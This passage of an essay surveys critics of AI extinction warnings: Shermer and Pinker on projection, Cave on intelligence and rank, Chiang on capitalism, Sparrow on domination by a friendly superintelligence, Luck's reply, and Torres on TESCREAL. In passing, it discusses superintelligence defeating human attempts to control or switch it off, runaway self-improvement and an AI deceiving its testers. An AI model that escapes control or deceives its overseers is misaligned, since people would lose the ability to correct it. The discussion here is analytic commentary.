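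Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, combines Pinker's point with a claim about feelings. He gave four reasons for doubt in 2017, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, and seven in Skeptic in 2024. Several concern time and probability. Engineers would see trouble coming, and a disaster would need a long chain of events, any of which might fail to happen. The reasons that concern projection depend on whether an AI has feelings. Evolution gave people emotions as shortcuts, because a brain small enough to fit through the birth canal can't calculate the odds of every danger. An AI doesn't need such shortcuts. Following the science writer Michael Chorost, Shermer argues that an AI without feelings can't want anything, so it can't want to turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips, as the AI does in Bostrom's best-known example.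 If it did acquire feelings, he argues, the people around it could reward and punish it, and it would learn that some things are wrong.

One of Shermer's own examples counts against the first half of this argument. He says IBM's Watson didn't even know it was playing a game when it beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a machine can defeat people without wanting to. The second half is at least as anthropomorphic as the scenarios he rejects, since he predicts that a machine with feelings would develop a "human-like moral sense". He also assumes that people could still punish the machine, which is what the two sides disagree about.

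Pinker recognises that projection explains only some of the warnings. He treats the King Midas problem separately and calls it self-refuting. He argues that it assumes people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to see what its makers meant. In his view, understanding what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

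This is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could understand perfectly what people meant and have no inclination to do it. Testing might reveal the problem in time, as Pinker expects, but that depends on how good the tests are and how patient the builders are. He worried little about either, partly because he thought progress was slow. In 2018 he wrote that he knew of no project to build AGI, though OpenAI published a charter that year which made AGI the company's purpose.

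This version explains some people's fear much better than others'. The people who greeted a leaping robot with jokes about Skynet probably did have a conqueror in mind. But the expert warnings often involve no conqueror, even as the critics summarise them. Shermer himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. Neither Pinker nor Zador and LeCun offer data on what worried people believe about machines' motives. A researcher could ask such people, explain the evolutionary argument to them, and see whether they became less worried.

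Projection might also lead people to overlook dangers. In *Domination*, the writer Matthew Butterick argues that people who picture AI in human form watch mainly for familiar kinds of risk. He thinks serious damage to politics, the economy or culture is much more likely than annihilation, and that many people would call such damage catastrophic too.

### Fear of losing first place

Another version of the argument is that people who are used to being the most intelligent beings on Earth, or the most privileged in their society, dread a machine that might treat them as they have treated others. The main statement of this in print is by the philosopher Stephen Cave, in *Intelligence* (2017). Cave grew up in England, where tens of thousands of 11-year-olds took an IQ test, the 11-Plus, which decided who would prepare for university and who would learn a trade. He writes that calling someone intelligent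 or unintelligent is always also a judgement about what that person may do. He is not surprised that, after more than two thousand years of such judgements, people dread very intelligent robots.

Cave returned to the subject in an academic paper. Cave, in *The Problem with Intelligence*, describes how the concept served to justify patriarchy, colonial rule and scientific racism, and identifies five ways in which this legacy might affect debates about AI. As an explanation of the fear, the argument can be reconstructed like this:

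1. Powerful people have long cited their superior intelligence as a right to rule over others.
2. Those who benefited came to assume that the more intelligent may rule the less intelligent.
3. By that standard a superintelligent machine would rank above them.
4. They therefore expect the machine to rule them, and to treat them as badly as the powerful have treated others.
5. So their fear comes from this expectation rather than from evidence about machines.

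The last line goes further than Cave, who claims only that the legacy might be influencing the debate. It also doesn't follow from the other four, because someone could hold all these assumptions about rank and also have good evidence about machines.

*Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) applies a similar idea to social class. *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Nicolas Villarreal's 2025 review of the book, quotes its example of an Amazon warehouse. Putting goods on shelves is demanding work that machines still do poorly, and it ranks low in the hierarchy. Watching the workers who do it ranks higher, but Amazon found the watching easier to automate. Blix and Glimmer say that the machine that watches workers is the one that reminds people of Skynet. They write that for people high in the hierarchy, the prospect of being treated like those at the bottom is "as scary as the thought of death".

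Villarreal doubts this. He points to the comments under Boston Dynamics videos, where people are alarmed by robots that merely move well. He thinks they are frightened by a general ability that anyone could use for any purpose. He also finds the explanation too neat for the people who give the warnings, who have written at great length about their reasons. He says the movement began about twenty years ago among isolated teenagers interested in science, who met on forums such as LessWrong. Villarreal doesn't count the comments or the teenagers, so his evidence is no firmer than that of the people who make the projection argument, but he at least cites things that could be counted.

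If fear of losing rank explains the worry, the people with the most rank to lose should worry most. In his 2017 essay, Cave cites the scholar Kate Crawford's observation that fear of rogue AI seems to be most common among white men in the West, but that may only reflect whom journalists quote. Pinker and LeCun are about as eminent as anyone in the debate, and neither is worried. A proper test would compare worried and unworried people of similar standing to see whether the worried ones care more about status or believe more firmly that intelligence confers a right to rule. It is just as reasonable to predict that people with less rank would worry more, because those whose ancestors were conquered have better grounds than most to fear a powerful newcomer.

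Cave's history bears on the risk itself in one way. Bostrom's case for concern begins with the idea that intelligence put humans in charge. The subtitle of Cave's essay calls intelligence a "fig-leaf" for domination. If colonial rule rested on ships, guns and laws rather than greater intelligence, its history is no evidence that the more intelligent side wins. The remaining evidence would be the comparison between humans and other animals, where the difference in intelligence is real.

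Lewis gives the opposite explanation, that elites think too little of human beings, and his evidence is mostly literary. In the novel *Life and Fate*, which he dates to 1959, Vasily Grossman imagined an electronic machine that would write poems, remember childhood and pity a sick puppy. Lewis asks why people who have lived through much less than Grossman can only imagine a machine that destroys them. But he has to treat Čapek, Asimov and the film-maker Fritz Lang as exceptions to the confidence of their time, and a single hopeful novel is weak evidence against three such exceptions. Motives are also easy to attribute in either direction. Alan Turing, for example, suspected in 1950 that people denied machines could think because they wanted to remain superior.

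### The company as the model for the machine

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. It keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields and destroys civilisation as a side effect. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, suggested that technologists find this plausible because they already know technology companies, which behave the same way. Start-ups also try to grow exponentially and eliminate their competitors while ignoring the consequences. Chiang wrote that when technologists try to imagine superintelligence, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

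The strawberry picker lacks insight, by which Chiang means the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He therefore finds it ironic that technologists hope to give AI systems goals that match human ones, when nobody did the same for Facebook or Amazon.

Chiang rejects the simpler theory that technology companies spread the fear to distract the public, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been giving the loudest warnings, and he was complacent. Chiang concludes that the fear is probably sincere and reflects technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. But Zuckerberg's complacency is evidence against this theory too. He ran the company whose motto was "Move fast and break things", so by Chiang's reasoning he should have been one of the most frightened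 people in the industry.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies resemble the imagined machines, but argued that this is because markets, like evolution and elections, push relentlessly toward one measure of success, and a superintelligence might do the same. Fusion power plants would likewise resemble stars because the same process drives both, and the existence of stars does not prove fusion power impossible. Alexander also showed how easily anyone can invent a story about projection. His example was that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because star physicists suck up their universities' money. He pointed out that the worry did not start in Silicon Valley, but with Bostrom at Oxford and with Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago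 then.

Alexander is right that a resemblance can't settle whether the danger is real. He doesn't try to show that it is, and some of his readers complained. He told them he would answer an argument about the machines themselves if Chiang made one. Chiang does make one briefly in his essay, arguing that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could equally well mean a kindly genie or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody else can understand. One reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any form, we have no reason to assume that most forms are safe. Chiang later made a fuller argument about the machines in The New Yorker, where he questioned whether programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

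In an interview at about the same time, which Downes.ca's *Ted Chiang* quotes, Chiang said that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". His 2017 essay had made a different claim, that billionaires were projecting their own conduct onto a machine. Most people don't own a technology company, and in the interview he says they fear what capitalism will do to them with the technology. That fear is a prediction about how owners will behave rather than a projection, and it may well be correct.

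Blix and Glimmer start from this later claim and ask why a machine should seem to have a will of its own. They write that an oil well can extract oil, but must do so once somebody owns it as capital. An executive who stops pursuing profit loses the job, and a company that does so loses its market, so the drive to expand belongs to nobody in particular. Blix and Glimmer call this drive a "will without a willer". Chatbots produce text that no author wrote, but readers can't help imagining one. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people attribute the drive for profit to this imagined author. On this reading, the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips describes a factory but leaves out its owners.

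They present this as a suspicion, and part of it doesn't fit the dates. Bostrom described the paperclip machine in 2003, when no chatbot could hold much of a conversation, so the illusion of an author can't have produced that story, though it may help to explain why so many people now find it convincing. Villarreal also disputes that owners are as helpless as the theory requires, because they can decide together whether to invest. Blix and Glimmer expect the same story to affect people differently according to class, since a chief executive may feel the drive for profit as his own while a worker feels it as a loss of freedom. This would be fairly easy to test by interviewing executives and workers to see whether they fear the same thing.

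This version of the argument keeps much of the danger but attributes it to a different source. Chiang, Blix and Glimmer all believe that companies and markets are already powerful, pursue a narrow goal and are not fully under anyone's control. Blix and Glimmer compare this to climate change, where humanity gained the power to alter the climate and now seems unable to stop doing so. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, reported that Chiang was asking how to keep AI from becoming "capital's willing executioners". Vinícius Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, blames "misplaced class anxiety" for stories of robot revolt, yet he fears that people will hand control of society to faulty automated systems that never become conscious.

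A risk researcher could agree with most of this. Competition for profit is a reason to expect companies to release powerful systems before they know how to control them, and Blix and Glimmer describe executives' excuse that someone else will do it if they don't. The main disagreement is over whether the danger would disappear without the profit motive. Chiang wants regulation and better-behaved companies, and he isn't worried about superintelligence as such. But Wiener's war-planning machine was dangerous even though it belonged to a government and had no profits to make.

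## Robert Sparrow: a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

Steven Pinker objected to the warnings on the grounds that an intelligent machine need not want to rule anyone, but Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, argues that people could lose their freedom even to a machine with no such wish. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought that once computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow asks why anyone would want to be even a well-treated pet, whereas most people who take that prospect seriously ask how to make sure the machines will be kind.

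Sparrow takes no side on whether such machines are likely. Many computer scientists think the discussion is silly, others just as clever are worried, and he writes that he struggles to form an opinion. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is a real risk of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until they far surpass people. The paper appeared online on 3 June 2023, four days after the statement on extinction, but it is not a reply to that statement. Sparrow had submitted it in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

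### Freedom as non-domination

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition that opposes arbitrary power. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than what philosophers call negative liberty, the more familiar idea that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. On his view, a horse is not free if its rider lets it go wherever it likes but keeps hold of the bridle.

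According to Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference affects choices that the other is in a position to make.

The first condition requires only the ability to interfere, so a master who never interferes still dominates. Power is arbitrary when those who hold it don't have to take account of the interests or opinions of the people affected. This definition allows republicans to reconcile freedom with law. A democratic state interferes with its citizens all the time, but they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Sparrow calls such power "hostage to reason" because the government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and loses its power if they remain unconvinced.

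Pettit's definition of domination doesn't require a drive to dominate. Zador and LeCun cite peaceable female elephants against the warnings, but the example doesn't answer Sparrow, because a machine with an elephant's temperament would still dominate people in Pettit's sense if it were powerful enough and nobody could restrain it.

### From non-domination to a halt in research

Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

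1. People are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over their choices, whether or not anyone uses it.
2. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices, and they would be unable to stop it.
3. A friendly superintelligence would have the same ability and would merely be disinclined to use it against them.
4. People who lived alongside a friendly superintelligence would therefore be unfree.
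5. So if there is a real risk that research will produce a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt that research.

Sparrow takes the second step of his argument from the risk researchers. He calls it "an article of faith" in their writing that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Anyone who thinks people could always switch the machine off will reject both his conclusion and theirs.

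Sparrow considers whether an AI's friendliness could preserve people's freedom. A friendly AI might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but he answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow finds some merit in this suggestion, which he takes from Stuart Russell, but objects that people could not remove the AI if it stopped following their wishes.

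The remaining possibility is a machine that is certain never to want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the machine could not turn against them, presumably because its design ruled out wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with that limit would be a real agent. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of human interests might differ from people's own.

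Pettit also offers an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are rich and others poor. Sparrow notes that an AI probably won't have eyes, and that looking into its surveillance cameras would reassure nobody. People would have reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it hard to make plans while wondering how their superior might react. Sparrow adds that many women and many employees already know what it is like to depend on someone who can make trouble for them at will.

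The eyeball test works among people because they usually know where they stand with one another. It might fail with a superintelligence, because a machine that was good at persuasion could make everyone feel like its equal. People would then pass the test despite having no power over the machine.

### A distraction, and some tapirs

Near the end of the paper, Sparrow writes that worrying about how to create friendly AI "is a distraction". He means that it diverts attention from the question of whether to build a superintelligence at all. This differs from the common complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already does. Sparrow finds it strange that people who think their own field might wipe out humanity don't try to have it banned, as countries have banned chemical and biological weapons. He says that many of them believe whatever can be invented will be, and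 that a few think the benefits justify the risk.

He also suspects that their idea of freedom is convenient for them. If a benevolent dictatorship is still a dictatorship, he argues, the wealth and influence of those who fund research on friendly AI may also be incompatible with liberty. In a footnote, he names Peter Thiel's foundation as a funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Elon Musk as a funder of the Future of Life Institute. He gives no evidence that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and the two institutes' record since then doesn't fit his suspicion well. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which Musk signed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has called for a worldwide halt.

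The word "distraction" is also too strong on Sparrow's own terms. Death is worse than life as a pet, even if both are bad, so if companies build superintelligence regardless of what philosophers advise, its friendliness will matter a great deal. He could reply that research on friendliness encourages people to go ahead by making the project look safe. That may be true, but he would need to provide evidence for it.

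In another footnote, Sparrow jokingly observes that nobody has worried in print that genetically modified, superintelligent tapirs (large plant-eating mammals with short trunks) might displace humanity. He argues that creating them looks no more impossible than creating a superintelligent computer, so people should be just as afraid of the tapirs if everything that can be invented will be invented.

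This is a good reply to anyone who argues from possibility and inevitability alone, since that argument gives no reason to single out AI. It also raises the question of when and why some technological possibilities become topics of "public handwringing" while others do not, which Sparrow says someone should address in another paper. The myth argument would give one answer, because there are centuries of stories about artificial servants and hardly any about brilliant tapirs, though Sparrow doesn't offer it himself.

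A more ordinary explanation is that well-funded companies are racing to build AGI, which is OpenAI's stated purpose, while no industry is trying to build intelligent tapirs. It makes sense to worry more about the technology that people are working on. Tapirs would also give people more time to react, because a tapir's pregnancy lasts about thirteen months, while a computer can copy a program almost at once, and the intelligence explosion that Sparrow assumes depends on software improving quickly. The joke would be more damaging if risk researchers ignored other dangerous technologies under development, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war in a book Sparrow had reviewed.

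### Sparrow's other writing

In his 2023 paper, Sparrow does not call the warnings fear-mongering or connect fear of AI with golems, Frankenstein or robot revolts. If the risk is real, he advises reconsidering whether to research AI at all, a more drastic step than many of the people who give the warnings recommend. The publications list on his website, which runs to May 2025, has no title about golems or fear-mongering either.

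Sparrow comes closest to the charge in *Defending the far future* (2020), his review of Ord's *The Precipice*. He remarks that "eccentric billionaires" fund several of the new centres for studying existential risk, and calls the book a manifesto, or even a bible, for the people on the centres' boards. On AI, he thinks Ord lacks the courage of his convictions. Ord recommends proceeding with caution because a few rogue actors could defeat any ban. Sparrow points out that rogue actors could also defeat regulation whenever it stood in the way of profit or national interest. He likens Ord to others who warn about new technologies without threatening the companies that develop them and often sponsor conferences on their dangers.

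In this review, Sparrow uses "distracting" in its usual sense, fearing that a focus on extinction will draw attention away from disasters that would not cause it, especially climate change. Ord judged that even 20°C of warming would probably not cause human extinction, though he called it an unparalleled tragedy, and Sparrow was not much reassured. But Sparrow ends the review by endorsing Ord's warning. Experts had predicted both the pandemic and global heating decades earlier, governments had failed to act, and he hopes they will not repeat the mistake with the other risks Ord describes.

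In August 2023 Sparrow was the guest in ABC Minefield's radio discussion *Does AI pose a threat to human life*. The programme's introduction mentions concerns that doomsday scenarios are "distracting us" from the way everyday AI corrupts language and the passing on of knowledge, but the programme does not attribute these concerns to Sparrow.

His work on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) does describe a danger of this everyday kind. In February 2023 he and two co-authors published the essay "Generative AI is dangerous—but not for the reasons you might think". *Bullshit universities* (Sparrow and Flenady 2025) cites it to support the claim that the output of these systems is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper then argues that the output is meaningless, borrowing the example of a small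 child who announces that the house is on fire and then sits down to play with a teddy bear. The child doesn't know what she is saying, because anyone who meant those words would be ready to run. In Sparrow and Flenady's view, machines cannot act at all, so their sentences have only the meaning that readers supply.

This is a problem for the earlier paper. A master in Pettit's sense decides as it pleases, and it is hard to see how something that cannot act could decide anything. In 2023 Sparrow avoided the problem by assuming that the machine is genuinely intelligent. But in the abstract of a talk, Sparrow and Flenady say that machines are unlikely ever to be moral agents. The threat they see is that a life spent dealing with machines would weaken people's standing as rational agents, because people establish that standing partly through recognition by others, which machines cannot give.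 If they are right, the master that Sparrow warned against may never exist. Even so, a machine that could not act in their sense might run a power grid or an army, and people might be unable to stop it.

Sparrow has himself been accused of alarmism, though about universities rather than extinction. Flenady and Sparrow (2025) argued in *Cut the bullshit* that generative AI can be neither a tutor nor a collaborator for students. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a rebuttal in the same journal, argues that they romanticise the past of higher education and confuse human intentions with the workings of a statistical system.

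### Luck's reply: would domination be so bad?

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, replied to the 2023 paper in the same journal. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), he uses air travel to explain why the question matters. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking, with release after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without asking about the odds of a crash. Likewise, if the best outcome a superintelligence could bring is life as a pet, and that life is bad, people can decide against building one without knowing the probability of extinction. Not everyone thinks such a life would be bad. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet", though he later signed the pause letter.

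Luck then argues that each of Sparrow's reasons applies equally well to God, who could interfere in human choices and whom nobody could overthrow or meet as an equal. If Sparrow is right, anyone who wants to be free should hope that God does not exist. Luck defines God only as a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, so that his argument does not rely on the floods and punishments of scripture. He also answers the doubt about whether a machine with fixed motives could be an agent, arguing that a decent person is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and is no less an agent for that.

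People who want God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests they give up the idea that complete freedom is desirable. He imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. The second future is better, although its AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to do so. He says parents already hold roughly this kind of power over their children.

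The alien example shows that domination could be better than the alternative. Sparrow had already allowed that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The comparison with parents is weaker, because children grow up and courts can remove them from parents who mistreat them, but nobody could remove people from the care of a superintelligence. Luck acknowledges that adults lack the vulnerability that may justify dominating children, and he doesn't claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

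He also says it would be egregiously anthropocentric to hope that no wise and benevolent alien civilisation exists merely because it could interfere with us. Other critics similarly accuse people who fear AI of human self-regard. But people can object to having a master without thinking themselves superior to anyone, just as citizens of a small country can object to being governed by a larger neighbour without thinking their own country is better.

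The comparison with God fails when people have to decide whether to build the machine, because Luck's God is good by definition. Engineers, by contrast, would have to find out whether their AI was good, perhaps by testing a system clever enough to deceive them. Gregory Kaebnick, of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, applies to AI Plato's question about whether the gods choose things because those things are good, or whether things are good because the gods choose them. Anyone who takes the second view of a superintelligence has no way to object to what it does, and Kaebnick warns that such blind acceptance is dangerous.

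Luck says that developing a friendly superintelligence might turn out very badly, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. His argument gives little encouragement to anyone who wants to build one, but it undercuts Sparrow's claim that worrying about friendliness is a distraction, because if some masters would be acceptable and others would not, people need to know which kind they are about to create.

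## Émile Torres: from defending the worry to attacking the movement behind it

Robert Sparrow named some wealthy backers of AI risk research in a footnote, whereas the philosopher and historian Émile Torres (who uses the pronoun "they") focuses on the people behind the warnings and knows many of them personally. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes their ten years as an active member of the movement, from 2009 to 2019, and cites a survey that ranked Torres sixth among contributors to the literature on existential risk. Torres has grown steadily more hostile to the movement since leaving, but their view of the danger itself has gone back and forth.

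### The reply to Shermer

In October 2017 Torres was still defending the warnings. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, replied to a Skeptic article in which Michael Shermer had blamed fear of AI on a false analogy between computers and human nature.

Torres answered that Shermer had the warning backwards. Risk researchers constantly tell one another not to attribute human traits to AI, and many of them worry because a machine's mind might work so differently from ours that nobody could predict its behavior. Torres wrote that the danger lay in goals that differ from ours, and that no serious expert was afraid of an "evil" or alpha male machine. Builders who clear land for a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants. A superintelligence could do the same to people without a robot body, by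 acting through any electronic device within its reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites.

Shermer had also argued that a machine without feelings can't want anything. Torres replied that a bulldozer without feelings can wreck a city if someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe. He also borrowed an example from the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who asks whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. Shermer expected people to see trouble coming, but Torres pointed out that AI systems, unlike cars, may be able to design better versions of themselves, so progress might suddenly speed up.

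The bulldozer example answers the point about feelings well, since one case of harm without desire is enough. But it doesn't show that a machine would be hard to stop, since somebody could climb into the cab and take the shoe away.

Torres's point about human values is weaker. In Torres's example, a passenger who orders a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible may arrive covered in vomit, so the car must also account for comfort, pedestrians and farmers' fields. Torres added that giving a superintelligence 90 per cent of the right values might be no better than dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number. But a wrong number reaches a stranger, while people who share most of their values usually get along. The comparison assumes that small errors in a machine's values would have enormous effects, which needs its own argument.

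Torres also objected to Shermer's division of thinkers into utopians and dystopians, because the same people were often both, as Torres was. Torres agreed with Nick Bostrom that the "default outcome" of superintelligence would be doom, but also believed that the future could be brighter than ever if people learned to control it. Torres has since attacked that hope more fiercely than the fear of doom.

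### Leaving the movement

In the spring of 2019, Torres spent a few months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and came away thinking that something was wrong. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, a 2025 interview with Midlane for the British magazine Tribune, Torres describes having been a true believer until then. Torres had worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and says cost was the main reason they had not signed up to have their body frozen after death.

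Torres first turned against longtermism. Moderate longtermists hold that making the far future go well is one of the key priorities of our time, and radical longtermists hold that it is the key priority. Torres thinks the radical version gives billionaires an excuse to ignore the poor, because on that view 700 million people in extreme poverty count for little beside the vast numbers who might one day live in space. In one of longtermism's founding documents, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that saving lives in rich countries should come before saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to influence the far future. Torres published the essay "Against Longtermism" in the magazine Aeon in 2021, according to Torres's CV.

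Yet Torres continued to warn about AI. In August 2022 The Washington Post published their essay "One Potential Side Effect of AI? Human Extinction", and Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* reported its argument that a superintelligence could wipe people out. Torres had by then publicly rejected longtermism for nearly three years, so at least one well-informed person feared extinction from AI without relying on that philosophy.

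### Two meanings of extinction

The following year, Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they regard as one bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human biology. Extropians, the first organised modern transhumanists, were strongly libertarian and eager to build advanced technology fast. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world abruptly. Modern cosmists want to re-engineer the universe as well as humanity. Rationalists belong to the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. The other two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism.

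Less than two weeks after the 2023 statement on extinction, Torres (2023) argued in the Salon article *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that some signatories did not mean by "extinction" what most people would suppose. The article distinguishes three kinds. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it dies out and leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres argues that adherents of the TESCREAL ideologies care only about final and normative extinction, because they count suitable successors as part of "humanity".

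Later that month, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres put the same point as a difference between two definitions of existential risk. In the colloquial sense, it is a risk that everyone on Earth will die. The canonical sense, as Torres calls it, is Bostrom's wider one, and Torres takes the potential that humanity might lose to mean colonising the universe and filling enormous computer simulations with happy digital people, perhaps 10^58 of them. The two definitions lead to these verdicts, on Torres's reading:

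| What happens | Catastrophe in the colloquial sense? | Catastrophe in the canonical sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing succeeds them | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that only makes paperclips kills everyone | Yes | Yes, because the successor has no value |
| Conscious posthumans take over and *Homo sapiens* dies out | Yes | No |
| People survive but can never become posthuman | No | Possibly |

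Torres supports the third row with quotations. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully concluded that the human race was in its last century. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller offered a "speculative argument" for engineering human extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. For the fourth row, Torres quotes Bostrom's warning about a permanent bar on transforming the species.

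So Torres is right that someone can warn of existential risk without wanting *Homo sapiens* to last. But the 2023 statement was about the first two rows, where the definitions agree. People have reason to stop an AI from killing everyone whether they look forward to posthumans or dread them. Someone can also accept that the species might someday turn into something else and still care about the deaths of people now alive.

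Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct, much like dying and being dead. Nearly everyone, including most of those who think the world would be better without people, agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. They disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss. Longtermists and transhumanists say it would. Torres is an "equivalence" theorist, who holds that the badness of extinction lies entirely in how it happens. On this view, the end of humanity would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children.

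In Salon, Torres complains that the movement would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, but on Torres's own theory the disappearance is not bad in itself either. The two positions are consistent if the objection is that people would not have agreed to disappear. Torres thinks that the pursuit of utopia will harm a great many people, and that almost nobody has asked Muslims, feminists or disabled people, for example, what future they would like. This complaint about consent is better than the one about definitions.

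The definitions affect how much some people would sacrifice to prevent an AI disaster. When someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population, since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres attributes this answer to the canonical definition, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence would leave none.

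Torres returned to Yudkowsky in October 2025 with *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Torres accuses both men of hiding their real goal, a safely controlled superintelligence and a posthuman future. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's remark that he isn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the organism "won't be better". Yudkowsky also said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about one another and enjoyed life, though he denied that people faced this choice.

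These remarks are strong evidence about what Yudkowsky values. The charge of concealment is harder to support, because Torres found the evidence in public conversations and in a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, that includes the line "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Still, the book could have told its readers this plainly. Torres also makes one quotation sound more definite by dropping a "maybe". Yudkowsky had wondered aloud whether there was "maybe" enough sentiment in people to clear the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park.

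### Eugenics and paradise

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024, as "The TESCREAL Bundle". They argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that the old racism, sexism, ableism and class prejudice are still widespread among the people building it. They say this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which can have proper safety protocols.

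They mainly criticize the wish to build AGI rather than the fear of it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page on the paper, Gebru's research institute DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and mentions that Sam Altman has put the price at seven trillion dollars.

Torres explained the history more informally in the Tribune interview. Some early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to transcend the human species, not just improve it, which Torres calls "eugenics on steroids". Modern transhumanism took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the other movements in the bundle grew out of it. Scholars classify transhumanism as "liberal" eugenics, in which individuals and parents make the choices that governments once forced on people. But Torres thinks the old attitudes survived, and gives as the chief example Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. It lists "dysgenic" pressures,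 the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than others and so lower humanity's average intelligence.

Bostrom did list this, in language that many readers find repugnant. He also noted that measured IQ had been rising, and thought other developments would overtake natural selection before it had time to matter. A more recent remark by Yudkowsky supports Torres better. He said he had moral doubts about having ordinary children once enhanced ones were possible, and compared it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". A survey could establish Torres's claim that pretty much everybody in the community believes in ranking people by IQ, but a few quotations from leading figures can't. If Torres is right about all of them, that is a reason to keep such people from deciding humanity's future, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

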